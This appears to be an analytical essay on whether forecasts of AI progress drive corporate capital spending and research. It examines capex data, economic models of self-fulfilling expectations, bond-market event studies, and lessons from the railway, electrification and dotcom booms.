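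Forecasters and investors can rely on each other's judgments. Sarma and colleagues write that models of AI progress based on compute increasingly shape investment. They also count capital investment among the inputs with predictive value, because it reflects informed bets by people who have something to lose. If some of those people got their optimism from the models, a forecaster who treats their spending as confirmation of the models is counting the same evidence twice.

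### Fear of being left behind

Executives often justify spending on AI by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. On an earnings call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai, the head of Alphabet, said that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting, partly because Alphabet could find other uses for spare data centres. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that it would be very unfortunate if Meta misspent a couple of hundred billion dollars, but that he saw a higher risk in spending too little.

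Such an argument does not require much confidence in AI. Suppose a company will waste *L* if it builds data centres and AI disappoints, and will lose *M* if AI succeeds and it has not built them. If *p* is the chance that AI succeeds, the company should build when

pM > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (L + M)

Suppose a company would waste $100 billion if it built AI that failed, and lose $900 billion if it didn't build and AI succeeded. It should build if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. An executive who makes this argument may privately think AI will probably disappoint. Large budgets are therefore weak evidence that the people who approve them expect AGI, and the size of *M* depends partly on what competitors do.

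Nadella shared this fear in private. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* describes an April 2022 email in which he worried that OpenAI would become the next Microsoft and Microsoft the next IBM. He wrote it before ChatGPT existed, so it is better evidence of his reasons than what he has said on stage. The article also cites a projected return of $92 billion, so the prospect of profit may have motivated him too.

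Alphabet's shares fell when it raised its planned capital spending for 2026 to $195–205 billion this July, SiliconANGLE reported. Amazon also raised its plan that month. Investors' approval does not explain Alphabet's decision to spend more, although one could suspect executives of talking about AI to please shareholders.

Founders and governments also describe AI as a race between countries. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be another reason to change OpenAI's structure. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from non-profit to company to government project. The Trump administration called its AI strategy of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that criticises the power of technology companies, argues that the Biden and Trump administrations both used public investment, executive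 orders and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead.

Japan's Fifth Generation project had a similar effect on American and British budgets in the 1980s. But most of the money now comes from companies, which would have commercial reasons to spend it even if China had no AI industry. Talk of a race has probably affected regulation and export controls more than budgets.

### Targets with dates

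In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, it said that by its own measurements it had reached the first target. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that someone had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

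OpenAI set the target, defined what counted as an intern, ran the tests and judged the result. The claim could still be true, since OpenAI's staff know more about the system than anyone else, and a company that publishes a date risks missing it in public. But to confirm the success, outsiders would need a definition that OpenAI had fixed in advance, tasks that someone else had chosen, and a count of the failures.

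Even if outsiders confirmed the success, that would not show that the target caused it. If managers chose September 2026 by extending a trend, they only forecast the date correctly. But if they moved researchers and chips onto the project to meet the date, the target did speed up the work, as IBM's order to its disk engineers did in 1990. An employee can follow such an order without believing the forecast.

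Defining AGI becomes more awkward when money depends on the definition. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft contained a clause that could have ended Microsoft's access to future models once OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. The AI Now Institute cites a report that the companies had defined AGI for this purpose as a system able to make $100 billion in profits. The companies dropped the clause in 2026.

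### What the critics have shown

The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will cure diseases and solve climate change, almost any spending on it looks justified, and so does almost any harm done in pursuing it. The institute thinks companies keep presenting AGI as close but not yet here so that investment continues. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, writes of "faith-based investment strategies". He adds that companies and defence contractors can sell their products by appealing to fears about AGI as easily as to hopes for it.

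Brockman's email about fundraising supports much of this, as does Altman's view of his competitors' finances. In October 2022, Altman told OpenAI's board in an email that Willison quotes that releasing a model would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". He evidently thought OpenAI could influence other investors' expectations.

But people with a motive to exaggerate can still be right, and backers can respond to results as well as to talk. "Faith-based" is a poor description of Microsoft's investment. Its executives heard the AGI pitch in 2017 and 2018 and declined, then invested after studying Google's lead and OpenAI's language models. Much larger investments followed GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which anyone could try. The AI Now Institute also overstates when it says everyone now regards the Strategic Computing programme of the 1980s as a failure, since the programme revived American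 work on speech recognition.

The institute makes a stronger argument when it says that working products do not prove AGI is close. It cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. An investor could agree with them and still expect to make money from language models.

Audétat tries to explain why gloomy stories about AI have spread so well. He argues that scientists and companies compete for people's limited attention, and that popular promises are more persuasive to funders. By about 2010 the public had heard too many optimistic promises about nanotechnology and the end of ageing, and disaster had become more believable. His main example is a 2013 study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Newspapers turned this into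 a prediction that half of all jobs would be automated by 2034. A later review examined about 200 reports on the future of work from 2013 to 2018, two thirds of them from the last two years of that period.

Audétat shows convincingly that the story spread, but it may not have spread because it was gloomy. A more balanced study in 2014 got almost no coverage, and he thinks this was probably because it contained no striking figure. His evidence that the attention led to investment is even weaker. He says the excitement ended almost overnight in March 2018, after a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. But Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI sixteen months later.

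## Whether expectations can be shown to cause AI investment

The reasons executives give for buying chips and data centres may not be their real ones, so economists have also tried to infer what companies and investors believe from what they buy. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) collects capital expenditure (capex) figures for the five American companies that do most of the buying. Capex is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips.

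| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 |

The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Up to 2025, the figures for Microsoft and Oracle cover financial years that end in June and May. Even so, the change is very large. The 2025 total is about 1.2 per cent of American GDP, a little below the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, and the 2026 forecast is 2.4 per cent.

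The companies have raised their plans since Wachter and Wachter wrote in June. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, totals the guidance that the four companies other than Oracle gave with their results in October at $720–740 billion for 2026. In January they had planned at least $640 billion. With $65 billion for Oracle, the total would be roughly $785–805 billion, slightly more than double the 2025 figure.

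Revenue is growing fast but is still below capex. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out computing power, including for AI. Its sales rose 39 per cent to $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard*, while Fitzgerald puts its capex for the quarter at $51.1 billion. Its AI revenue must be smaller still, because AWS also sells ordinary storage and computing. Servers last for years (Alphabet expects six from its own), so a company can sensibly spend more than it takes in for a while, but only if it expects customers in the later years. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and capex, fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion.

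### Working backwards from budgets to beliefs

Wachter and Wachter treat the spending as a clue to what managers think AI is worth. In their model, the AI sector's output depends on its capital and its productivity, and companies keep adding capital until the last dollar is only just worth spending. The capital they want is

K* = z(αΩ / (r + δ))^(1/(1−α))

where

Ω = (1 − p) + pe^((1−α)ξ)

Here *K\** is the desired stock of capital and *z* is the sector's current productivity. *α*, set at one third, is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. *r* is the yearly return that investors require, 15 per cent, and *δ* is the share of capital that wears out or becomes obsolete each year, 25 per cent. Together, *r* and *δ* mean that each $100 of AI capital has to earn $40 a year.

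Managers assign probability *p* to a jump in productivity next year. A jump of size *ξ* would multiply productivity by e^ξ, and the possibility of a jump multiplies the expected earnings of capital by Ω. If managers expect no jump, *p* is zero and Ω is 1.

To estimate the jump, Wachter and Wachter assume that it happened shortly before 2024, and that until 2028 managers expect no more of them. They suppose that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out, so the stock of capital was 155/0.25, or $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 they expect the five companies to spend $2,452 billion. That includes their own estimate of $1,090 billion for 2027, for which no company had yet given a formal forecast. The money has to replace a quarter of the old stock, enlarge the stock in proportion to productivity, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of three years. This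 gives

e^ξ = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

Managers must therefore believe that AI has become about 2.7 times as productive, because on a smaller jump the investment would lose money.

The formula also shows how a belief about the future could raise spending. With *α* = 1/3 and *ξ* = 0.99 (the 2.7-fold jump), *p* rises from 0 to 0.5 and Ω from 1 to 1.47 if managers come to see an even chance of another such jump next year. The capital they want rises by about 78 per cent, from $1,669 billion to $2,966 billion in Wachter and Wachter's figures, even though present productivity hasn't changed.

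However, if *p* is 1, desired capital rises exactly 2.7-fold. A manager who is certain the jump will come next year wants as much capital as one whose AI has already improved that much. So we can't tell from capex totals whether companies are responding to the AI they have or the AI they expect. Wachter and Wachter accept that some of the current spending may anticipate later jumps, in which case the jump they infer is too large.

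A more basic problem is that the method assumes that beliefs about profit drive investment, so it can't test whether they do. Suppose a chief executive doubled his AI budget only because he didn't want to look timid beside his rivals. The formula would still give a larger *ξ*, and we would wrongly conclude that he had become more confident about AI.

Wachter and Wachter say that they estimate what managers believe, and that the managers may be wrong. In slides on the paper, they write that if the boom does not come, the investment will be "the largest capital misallocation in history". They also consider a race in which each company invests as if it will win most of the market, so that together the companies build more than any consistent set of beliefs could justify. When they repeat the calculation for each company separately, the jump ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.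 The companies are buying similar equipment and reading the same research, so it seems unlikely that their opinions of the technology differ by a factor of three. Their budgets probably also depend on their customers, their rivals and how small they were to begin with.

### Before and after ChatGPT and DeepSeek

A better test would use an event that changed people's beliefs on a known date. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and many people became much more hopeful about AI almost at once. Yet the five companies spent slightly less in 2023 than in 2022, partly because Amazon was cutting back after expanding its warehouses during the pandemic. The other four spent about 7 per cent more, and the large increase came only in 2024.

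Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its spending earlier. Its capex rose from $28 billion to $44 billion in the financial year that began in July 2023, seven months after ChatGPT came out. We would expect a delay of that length if beliefs mattered, since companies have to find land, electricity and chips before they can spend much. But ChatGPT also brought customers. Microsoft was soon selling AI services to companies that wanted them straight away, and the timing fits equally well if it was investing to meet that demand.

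The second event should have pushed spending the other way. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best and had apparently cost far less to train. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors worried that AI companies would need fewer chips. Capex nevertheless rose by 69 per cent in 2025, after rising by 51 per cent the year before. A few days before Nvidia's fall, Meta had announced that it planned to spend $60–65 billion, and it ended up spending $72 billion.

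Beliefs may still affect budgets. R1 changed two expectations at once. It suggested that a given level of AI would need less hardware, which is a reason to buy less, and that AI was improving faster than people had thought, which is a reason to buy more. Managers may also have expected cheaper AI to attract so many more users that their companies would need the chips anyway. Yearly spending totals are crude evidence, since they reflect everything else that affected spending in 2025.

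The reaction to the October 2026 results shows shareholders' opinions more clearly. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day, their worst fall ever. Investors were mainly worried about slower growth in its search business. Alphabet had just confirmed its budget for 2026 and said that it would spend significantly more in 2027. It had also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so its managers could not have cut spending quickly even if they had lost faith. Microsoft lowered its plan for 2026 by $5 billion, but only because suppliers had delivered capacity late. A company's capex therefore does not always follow the beliefs of its managers or shareholders.

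### Interest rates and AI forecasts

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses government bonds to look for beliefs about AI outside the AI companies. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect what investors know.) People who expect AI to make everybody rich, or to kill everybody, have less reason to save. If many people expected either outcome, they would lend less, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. In 2023 the real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. The paper concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or the market was badly wrong. Chow and colleagues set out the theory in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

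In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that interest rates fall when a laboratory releases an impressive model, which is the opposite of what this reasoning predicts. In their 2026 revision, they looked at 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured how the yields on American government bonds (the rates an investor earns by buying at the current price) changed from several weeks before each date to several weeks after. On average, long-term yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point and stayed lower for weeks.

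Yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance would produce such a result. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. With a window of 15 trading days on either side, and after a correction for the number of bonds tested, the probability of a result at least this extreme was about 4 per cent. With 30 days it was 13 per cent. Another test, which shifted the bond data in time instead of choosing new dates, gave 8 and 15 per cent for the same windows. The result is suggestive, but its strength depends a good deal on the choice of window and test.

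They also used Metaculus, a forecasting website, to sort the releases. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved closer around the dates of 17 releases and further away around the dates of 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17. This links yields to news about AI progress, but in the opposite direction from the one the simple theory predicts. Taken literally, their basic model implies that a typical release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.1 points. Either effect would be odd for releases that forecasters took as signs of faster progress.

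Other theories do not lead to this result. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to almost zero. This can happen if the gains go mostly to people who own shares, leaving the households that buy safe bonds worse off. Howard Kung, James Paron and a colleague suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that investors in government debt are in effect betting on productivity, because faster growth improves the government's finances and makes its bonds safer. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth of about 7 per cent raises the safe rate by only half a percentage point, because the future also becomes riskier.

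Low interest rates are therefore weak evidence that investors doubt AI. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth had not appeared in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) describes the general difficulty as a joint test. Anyone who infers beliefs from prices is also testing a theory of how prices work, so when the result looks wrong, either the assumed beliefs or the theory may be at fault.

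Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives a further reason for caution. He added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to an earlier and smaller version of Andrews and Farboodi's sample. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point for a typical closed release and rose by about as much for a typical open one, and the effect across all 47 releases was roughly zero. Yet forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved similarly around both kinds of release. If yields reflected beliefs about AI progress in general, open and closed models should have had similar effects. Investors may think the two have different consequences for the economy, or the release dates may have coincided with unrelated news. Björkegren also points out that the original estimates imply a very large total effect, with the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowering long-term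 yields by 1.5 percentage points from an average of about 4.25%.

Even if we accept the results, they are evidence that AI progress affects investors' expectations, not that expectations affect spending. A release could in principle raise capex by lowering borrowing costs, but the effect would be tiny. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, cutting the required return by a tenth of a percentage point raises the desired capital by about 0.4 per cent.

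### Other explanations for the boom

To show that expected progress causes investment, one has to rule out other causes or at least estimate how much they contribute. Each possible cause would lead us to expect different observations.

| Main cause of the spending | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Present demand | Companies build when orders exceed capacity, and stop when they don't |
| Cheap finance | Borrowing gets easier first, and companies outside AI also invest more |
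| Copying rivals | A company raises its budget after a rival does, whatever its own orders |
| Progress that raises both hopes and budgets | Budgets follow better models, and forecasts add nothing once we know how good the models are |
| Expected progress | Companies build beyond their orders, and change budgets when forecasts change |

Cheap finance is the least convincing explanation. According to the formula, a lower required return could explain a 2.7-fold rise in desired capital by itself only if investors accepted a loss of about 4 per cent a year. Lenders also don't seem to be offering AI companies better terms. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) found that private credit funds, which lend directly to companies instead of buying their bonds, charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate and other companies 6.1. If money had been cheap for everyone,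 other industries should have invested more too, but American companies' spending on equipment would have fallen at the end of 2025 without AI.

The order of events supports the same conclusion. The large technology companies had long paid for most of their investment from their own earnings, and they turned to debt as their plans outgrew those earnings. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI companies raised $243 billion by selling bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Finance may still determine how long the boom can last.

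Present demand explains much more of the investment. In October 2026 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. Sales of its cloud service Azure had grown 48 per cent in a year, and Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. If customers are waiting for computers, a company has reason to buy more whether or not it expects AGI.

But demand cannot fully explain this investment. Meta has no cloud business comparable to Amazon's or Microsoft's, yet it plans to spend about five times as much in 2026 as in 2023. It says that its AI model Muse takes a lot of computing to run, and that a more than tenfold improvement in efficiency over the next year will allow it to make a profit once revenue has grown. Meta is therefore paying now for a product that makes financial sense only if the technology improves.

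Some of the demand itself comes from expectations. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on its contracts to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with computing that will use several gigawatts of electricity. To Amazon these are firm orders, but it could lose them if the investors behind OpenAI and Anthropic stopped expecting better models. A study of Amazon alone would attribute Amazon's spending to fill these orders to demand and miss the expectations behind it.

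Copying is hard to detect in yearly figures. All five companies raised their capex sharply in 2025, but they could have been copying one another or responding to the same improvement in AI. Quarterly announcements would be better evidence, because a researcher could check whether Alphabet tends to raise its budget just after Microsoft does, in quarters when Alphabet's own orders haven't changed.

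Expectations and investment may rise together because AI progress raises both, and this is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A mistake about how good AI is would be a useful test, because it would change expectations without changing AI itself. Suppose a well-known benchmark greatly overstated AI's abilities, and somebody found the error a year later. If companies that relied on the benchmark had ordered more chips during that year than similar companies that ignored it, their expectations would probably be the reason.

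Researchers could also survey managers at many firms about how good they expect AI to be in three years, then check whether the firms with higher expectations later spent more than others with similar orders, cash and experience with AI. The survey should include ordinary buyers of AI as well as the five giants, because five companies are too few for this comparison. Better still, the researchers could give new information about AI to a randomly chosen group of the managers.

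### Researchers and what they publish

We can learn little from the evidence on data centres about why people go to work on AI. A researcher can change jobs in months, while a data centre takes years to plan and build, so hiring should respond faster to a change in beliefs. A researcher also has no customers whose orders might explain the move. In this respect, the recruits who gave up large salaries to join OpenAI in 2016, when it had nothing to sell, are better evidence of belief than a company that expands because customers are already using all its computers, but they were a small group.

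Hiring has since become harder to interpret. AI companies now have revenue and pay very well, so a growing staff may reflect high wages rather than faith in the technology. The number of people who move to AI when it pays no better than their old field would be more informative.

Counting published papers would also be misleading, because expectations can make laboratories publish less. Björkegren recounts that OpenAI freely released the code and weights of its first language model. It released the second in stages, saying it feared misuse, and kept the weights of later models to itself. Some observers noticed that the secrecy began when the models became commercially useful. Whether OpenAI expected harm or profit, it shared less as it came to expect more from the technology. The number of papers from such companies could therefore fall while their research increases.

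### How strong the case is

Expectations of some kind almost certainly affect AI investment. Alphabet expects its data centres to last between 7 and 40 years, and nobody would build them just to fill this quarter's orders. But the same is true of hotels, so this doesn't show that belief in AI progress has any special effect.

Belief that AI will keep improving probably accounts for part of the spending. Meta's plans are hard to explain without it, and so are the contracts of AI companies that depend on investors. But there is no good estimate of how large that part is. Wachter and Wachter's 78 per cent is a calculation of what would happen if their model were right and managers changed their minds in a certain way. The bond studies give conflicting results on which way yields move, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek each changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate the effect of expectations.

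Showing that forecasts of AI progress fulfil themselves is harder than showing that they increase investment, because one must also show that the extra investment made AI improve by the forecast date. If orders for computing fall, the companies' responses may provide better evidence of whether expectations drive their investment. Companies that were building for present demand would probably stop, while any that were counting on better AI would probably continue for as long as they could find the money.

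## When optimism about a technology makes itself true

Even if optimism makes companies spend more on AI, the spending may buy less progress than they hoped for. Let *e* be the progress that people forecast, *I*(*e*) the investment that the forecast prompts, and *F* the function that turns investment into progress. The forecast comes true when

e = F(I(e))

Mathematicians call a value of *e* that satisfies this equation a fixed point. A correct forecast satisfies it even if the forecast had no effect on the outcome, so one fixed point doesn't show that belief matters. Belief can decide the outcome only if there are at least two fixed points, because then people would also have been right if they had expected another one.

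### A worked example

Suppose a technology improves by 2 points a year without any funding, and each unit of spending adds 0.1 points. Investors spend 100 units if they expect at least 10 points of progress, and nothing otherwise. If they expect 2 points, they spend nothing and get 2. If they expect 12, they spend 100 and get 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12. Either forecast comes true if investors believe it, and anyone who saw only one outcome would think the forecasters had simply understood the technology.

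Now suppose that each unit of spending adds only 0.05 points. Investors who expect 12 points spend 100 units and get 7. That is less than they require, so they stop spending, and progress falls back to 2. Their spending raised progress while it lasted, but not by enough to make their expectation true.

Finally, suppose the technology improves by 11 points without funding, and each unit of funding again adds 0.1. Investors who expect only 2 points don't invest, but they see 11 anyway. This persuades them to invest, and progress rises to 21, so pessimism can delay investment by a year but can't last.

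| Progress without funding | Progress added by each unit of spending | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 2 or 12 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2 only |
| 11 | 0.1 | 21 only |

A forecast can also cause progress without coming true. If a technology improves by 2 points without funding and by 0.1 more for each unit of funding, 100 units produce 12 points of progress. An enthusiast who predicts 30 points raises the same 100 units as one who predicts 12, so his forecast is wrong. But if nobody had been so hopeful, progress would have been only 2 points.

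In the example, raising the forecast from 2 to 12 raises progress by the same 10 points, so the loop strength *k* averages exactly 1 between the two forecasts. The average is 1 between any two fixed points. A loop that is weak almost everywhere can therefore still have two outcomes if it is strong over some range, such as around the point where investors decide to commit. Diminishing returns to research make such a range less likely.

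### Why it takes many investors

Belief determines the outcome only when many people have to contribute and none of them can count on the others to do so. A single investor who had 100 units and knew the formula would calculate that spending the money produces 12 points and spend it, without needing any faith.

Suppose 100 investors have one unit of money each, and each profits only if progress reaches 10 points, which takes 80 units. An investor who expects fewer than 80 people to contribute will keep her money. If everyone else expects the same, they will keep theirs too, and she will have been right. This is an example of strategic complementarity, in which each person has more reason to contribute when others do. Chip makers' suppliers faced the same problem and solved it with a roadmap.

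The economist Paul Rosenstein-Rodan described a version of self-fulfilling optimism in 1943. If one large shoe factory opens in a poor region, its workers will not spend all their wages on shoes, so the factory may fail. If many factories making different goods open together, their workers can buy one another's products, and all of them may succeed.

*Implementation Cycles* (Shleifer, 1986) applies the idea to innovation. In its model, firms in different industries invent things at different times, but each chooses when to bring its invention to market. A firm earns extra profit only until rivals copy it, so it wants to launch when customers have plenty to spend. Customers have the most to spend when many firms are launching at once and paying out their profits. If every firm expects a boom next year, they all wait until then to launch, and launching together creates the boom. Firms make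 the inventions whatever they expect, so expectations determine only when the inventions reach the market.

In *Growth Cycles* (1998), George Evans, Seppo Honkapohja and Paul Romer built a model in which expectations affect the growth rate itself. It has several kinds of capital that make one another more useful, as computers and software do. When people expect fast growth, they invest in many kinds of capital at once, each raises the return on the others, and growth is fast. Expectations of slow growth also prove right, because people invest little and returns are low. The economy can switch between fast and slow growth without any change in the underlying technology. Evans and his colleagues also showed that people could arrive at these expectations by following a fairly simple learning rule, which makes the result more plausible.

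Such models usually assume that everyone knows what everyone else believes. Scaramozzino and Vulkan (1999) dropped that assumption from Shleifer's model by letting each firm see economic conditions inaccurately, and found that even small inaccuracies changed the results significantly. *Implementation Cycles in the New Economy*, which extends the same model to the American boom of the 1990s, explains why. Waiting for a boom is risky for firms that aren't sure others are waiting too, so they launch early, and cycles driven by expectations can temporarily disappear.

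In many models of this kind, a little private uncertainty leaves only one possible outcome, which depends on the facts about the technology. A public announcement can restore the other outcome, because each investor then knows that the others have heard it too. This may be one reason to announce a billion dollars in funding or a roadmap with dates, rather than tell investors one at a time.

Watching other investors can also mislead. In a model of herding by Taschereau-Dumouchel and a co-author (2023), investors do not know how good a new technology is, and they judge it partly by how much others invest. If the technology is unproductive but early investors are too hopeful, others take their high spending as a sign that the technology is good and spend more themselves, until the boom turns into a crash. Expectations and investment reinforce each other while the technology contributes nothing,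 as they did among Ponzi's customers.

### Caballero's threshold

The most detailed attempt to apply such reasoning to AI is *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, in which the MIT economist Ricardo Caballero (2026) asks whether investors who overvalue AI companies could leave the economy permanently richer.

Caballero changed the argument considerably between January and July. In the January version, the boom was rational but fragile. It lasted as long as investors' beliefs stayed coordinated, and a loss of confidence could cause a self-fulfilling crash. In the July version, investors are mistaken. They expect an extra return on AI capital that does not exist, and they learn this gradually.

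The revised model starts with an economy that has little AI. Normally, each additional machine earns less than the one before, because the number of workers who can use it is limited. But a data centre can do some of the workers' tasks, so building one is partly like hiring people. Each additional unit of capital therefore earns as much as the last over a wide range. More of the economy's income goes to the owners of capital. In this model, they become more willing to save as they get wealthier, so they accept a lower return.

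Owners will keep a given stock of capital only if it earns enough to replace what wears out and to pay the return they require. If we round the normal price of a unit of capital to 1, the payout it needs is

δ + ρ / (1 + θK)

Here *K* is the capital stock and *δ* is the share of it that wears out each year. People with almost no wealth would require a return of *ρ*, and *θ* sets how fast the required return falls as they get richer.

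Caballero's figures are only illustrative, so we can use simpler ones. Let *δ* and *ρ* both be 10 per cent, let *θ* be 1, and let AI capital earn 14 per cent a year. At a stock of 1, owners require a return of 15 per cent, so they let the stock shrink. At a stock of 1.5, they require exactly 14 per cent. Above 1.5, they require less than 14 per cent, so they keep building until AI runs short of data, power or suitable tasks and returns start to fall. The economy can therefore settle at a low or a high level of capital, with a threshold of 1.5 between them.

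Investors who value capital correctly will not take the economy across the threshold from below, but optimists might. Each data centre they build reduces the optimism needed to justify the next. At a stock of 1, they have to overestimate the return by 2 percentage points to find 14 per cent acceptable. At 1.25, an overestimate of 1 point is enough, and at 1.5 they don't need to overestimate it at all.

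Meanwhile, disappointing results reduce investors' optimism. In Caballero's model, an initial overestimate *x*₀ shrinks to *x*₀ / (1 + *ht*) after *t* years, where *h* is the initial speed of learning. If investors start 4 points too optimistic and *h* is 0.25, they are 2 points too optimistic after four years and 1 point after twelve. The stock of capital must therefore pass 1 within four years and 1.25 within twelve. If *h* is 1, it must pass the same levels within one year and three years.

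If capital passes the threshold in time, share prices still fall, but the economy keeps the data centres and builds more. If investors lose their optimism too soon, prices crash and nobody replaces the extra capital as it wears out. In both cases wages stay at or above their starting level. They are higher after a successful boom, although workers receive a smaller share of total income. Investors bear the loss when share prices fall.

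Their forecast never comes true, even in the successful case, because nobody receives the extra return. They resemble the enthusiast who predicted 30 points and got 12. The model therefore describes a mistake with lasting effects rather than a strictly self-fulfilling forecast.

Caballero also assumes a fixed amount of work that each unit of AI capital can do. In his model, optimism leads people to build more data centres, but it does not improve the software that runs in them. He shows how a society might come to build enough of a technology that already works, but he does not address whether research will succeed.

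Interest rates are a weak test of the model because it predicts that they will rise during the boom and end up lower than before. Caballero thinks the fall in bond yields that Andrews and Farboodi found around releases of AI models is consistent with the lower final rate, but he could have attributed a rise in yields to the boom.

### A race for a few winning positions

In Caballero's model, investors build too little unless they are overoptimistic. By contrast, *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models an industry whose firms build too much because they are rivals.

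A textbook contest shows why this happens. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If the others spend $16 billion each, the fifth does best by spending $16 billion too. Together they spend $80 billion. If they had spent $1 billion each, they would have had the same chances and saved $75 billion. Each company ignores that its spending lowers the others' chances.

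Spending on AI also improves the product, so some of it is worthwhile. The BIS model therefore compares what the companies invest with the amount that would be best for society. Using company accounts and published deals, the paper estimates that they invest about 1.5 times that amount. The estimate rises to about three times that amount if demand is less elastic, meaning that cheaper AI attracts fewer extra customers.

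Larger booms end in deeper busts in this model. Companies rush to invest early to gain a lead. They finance part of this investment with debt and circular deals, such as a supplier buying a stake in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. If revenue disappoints, they may all have to sell specialised hardware at once to few buyers. One company's failure can then spread to others that own its shares or depend on its orders.

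Caballero's model has no debt or unemployment, which partly explains why workers fare so well in it when a boom fails. The BIS paper adds debt and concludes that only a strong rise in the technology's productivity can sustain the boom. A BIS bulletin gives a milder assessment, that the risks to financial stability are moderate, though it adds that AI companies must meet high earnings expectations.

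An estimate that investment is 1.5 times the efficient amount depends heavily on the model behind it, because nobody can observe that amount. Overinvestment also doesn't imply that AI will improve slowly, since the extra spending may well speed up progress and still cost more than that progress is worth.

### What earlier booms left behind

BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) describes four booms in which a real breakthrough attracted more capital than it could repay: the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s, the electrification boom of the late 1920s and the dotcom boom. Each ended with falling investment and a recession. Caballero's paper opens with a kinder judgment on the 1920s boom from John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1931 that although some of the investment was ill-judged, the world had been "enormously enriched by the constructions" of 1925 to 1929.

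The railway mania supports both judgments. Railway shares lost more than half their value between 1845 and 1850, and companies never built about a third of the lines that Parliament authorised. But the projects Parliament approved between 1844 and 1846 produced more than 6,000 miles of track, over half the length of Britain's present network, and trains could use the embankments and tunnels for generations.

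Telecommunications companies similarly laid far more optical fibre in the late 1990s than anyone needed at the time, and most of it was still idle in 2002. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, went bankrupt that January, but its network kept operating under new owners. New owners can keep using fibre because the glass lasts for decades, and engineers can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Wang and Chen point out that internet infrastructure, online shopping and search became central to the economy even though investors had greatly overvalued many internet companies.

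AI chips age much faster. If performance per dollar keeps rising by 49 per cent a year, as Epoch AI has measured since 2023, a new chip will do about seven times as much work per dollar in five years. A $10,000 chip bought today will then compete with a new one that does the same work for about $1,400. Companies disagree about how long servers will stay useful. In 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years.

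If a railway loses 2 per cent of its value a year, 82 per cent is left after ten years, compared with 6 per cent for AI capital that loses 25 per cent a year, the rate that Wachter and Wachter assume. At that rate, a company with $100 billion of AI capital has to spend $25 billion a year to keep the same amount. Investors can therefore fund a railway during a single period of enthusiasm, but they have to renew their commitment to AI every few years.

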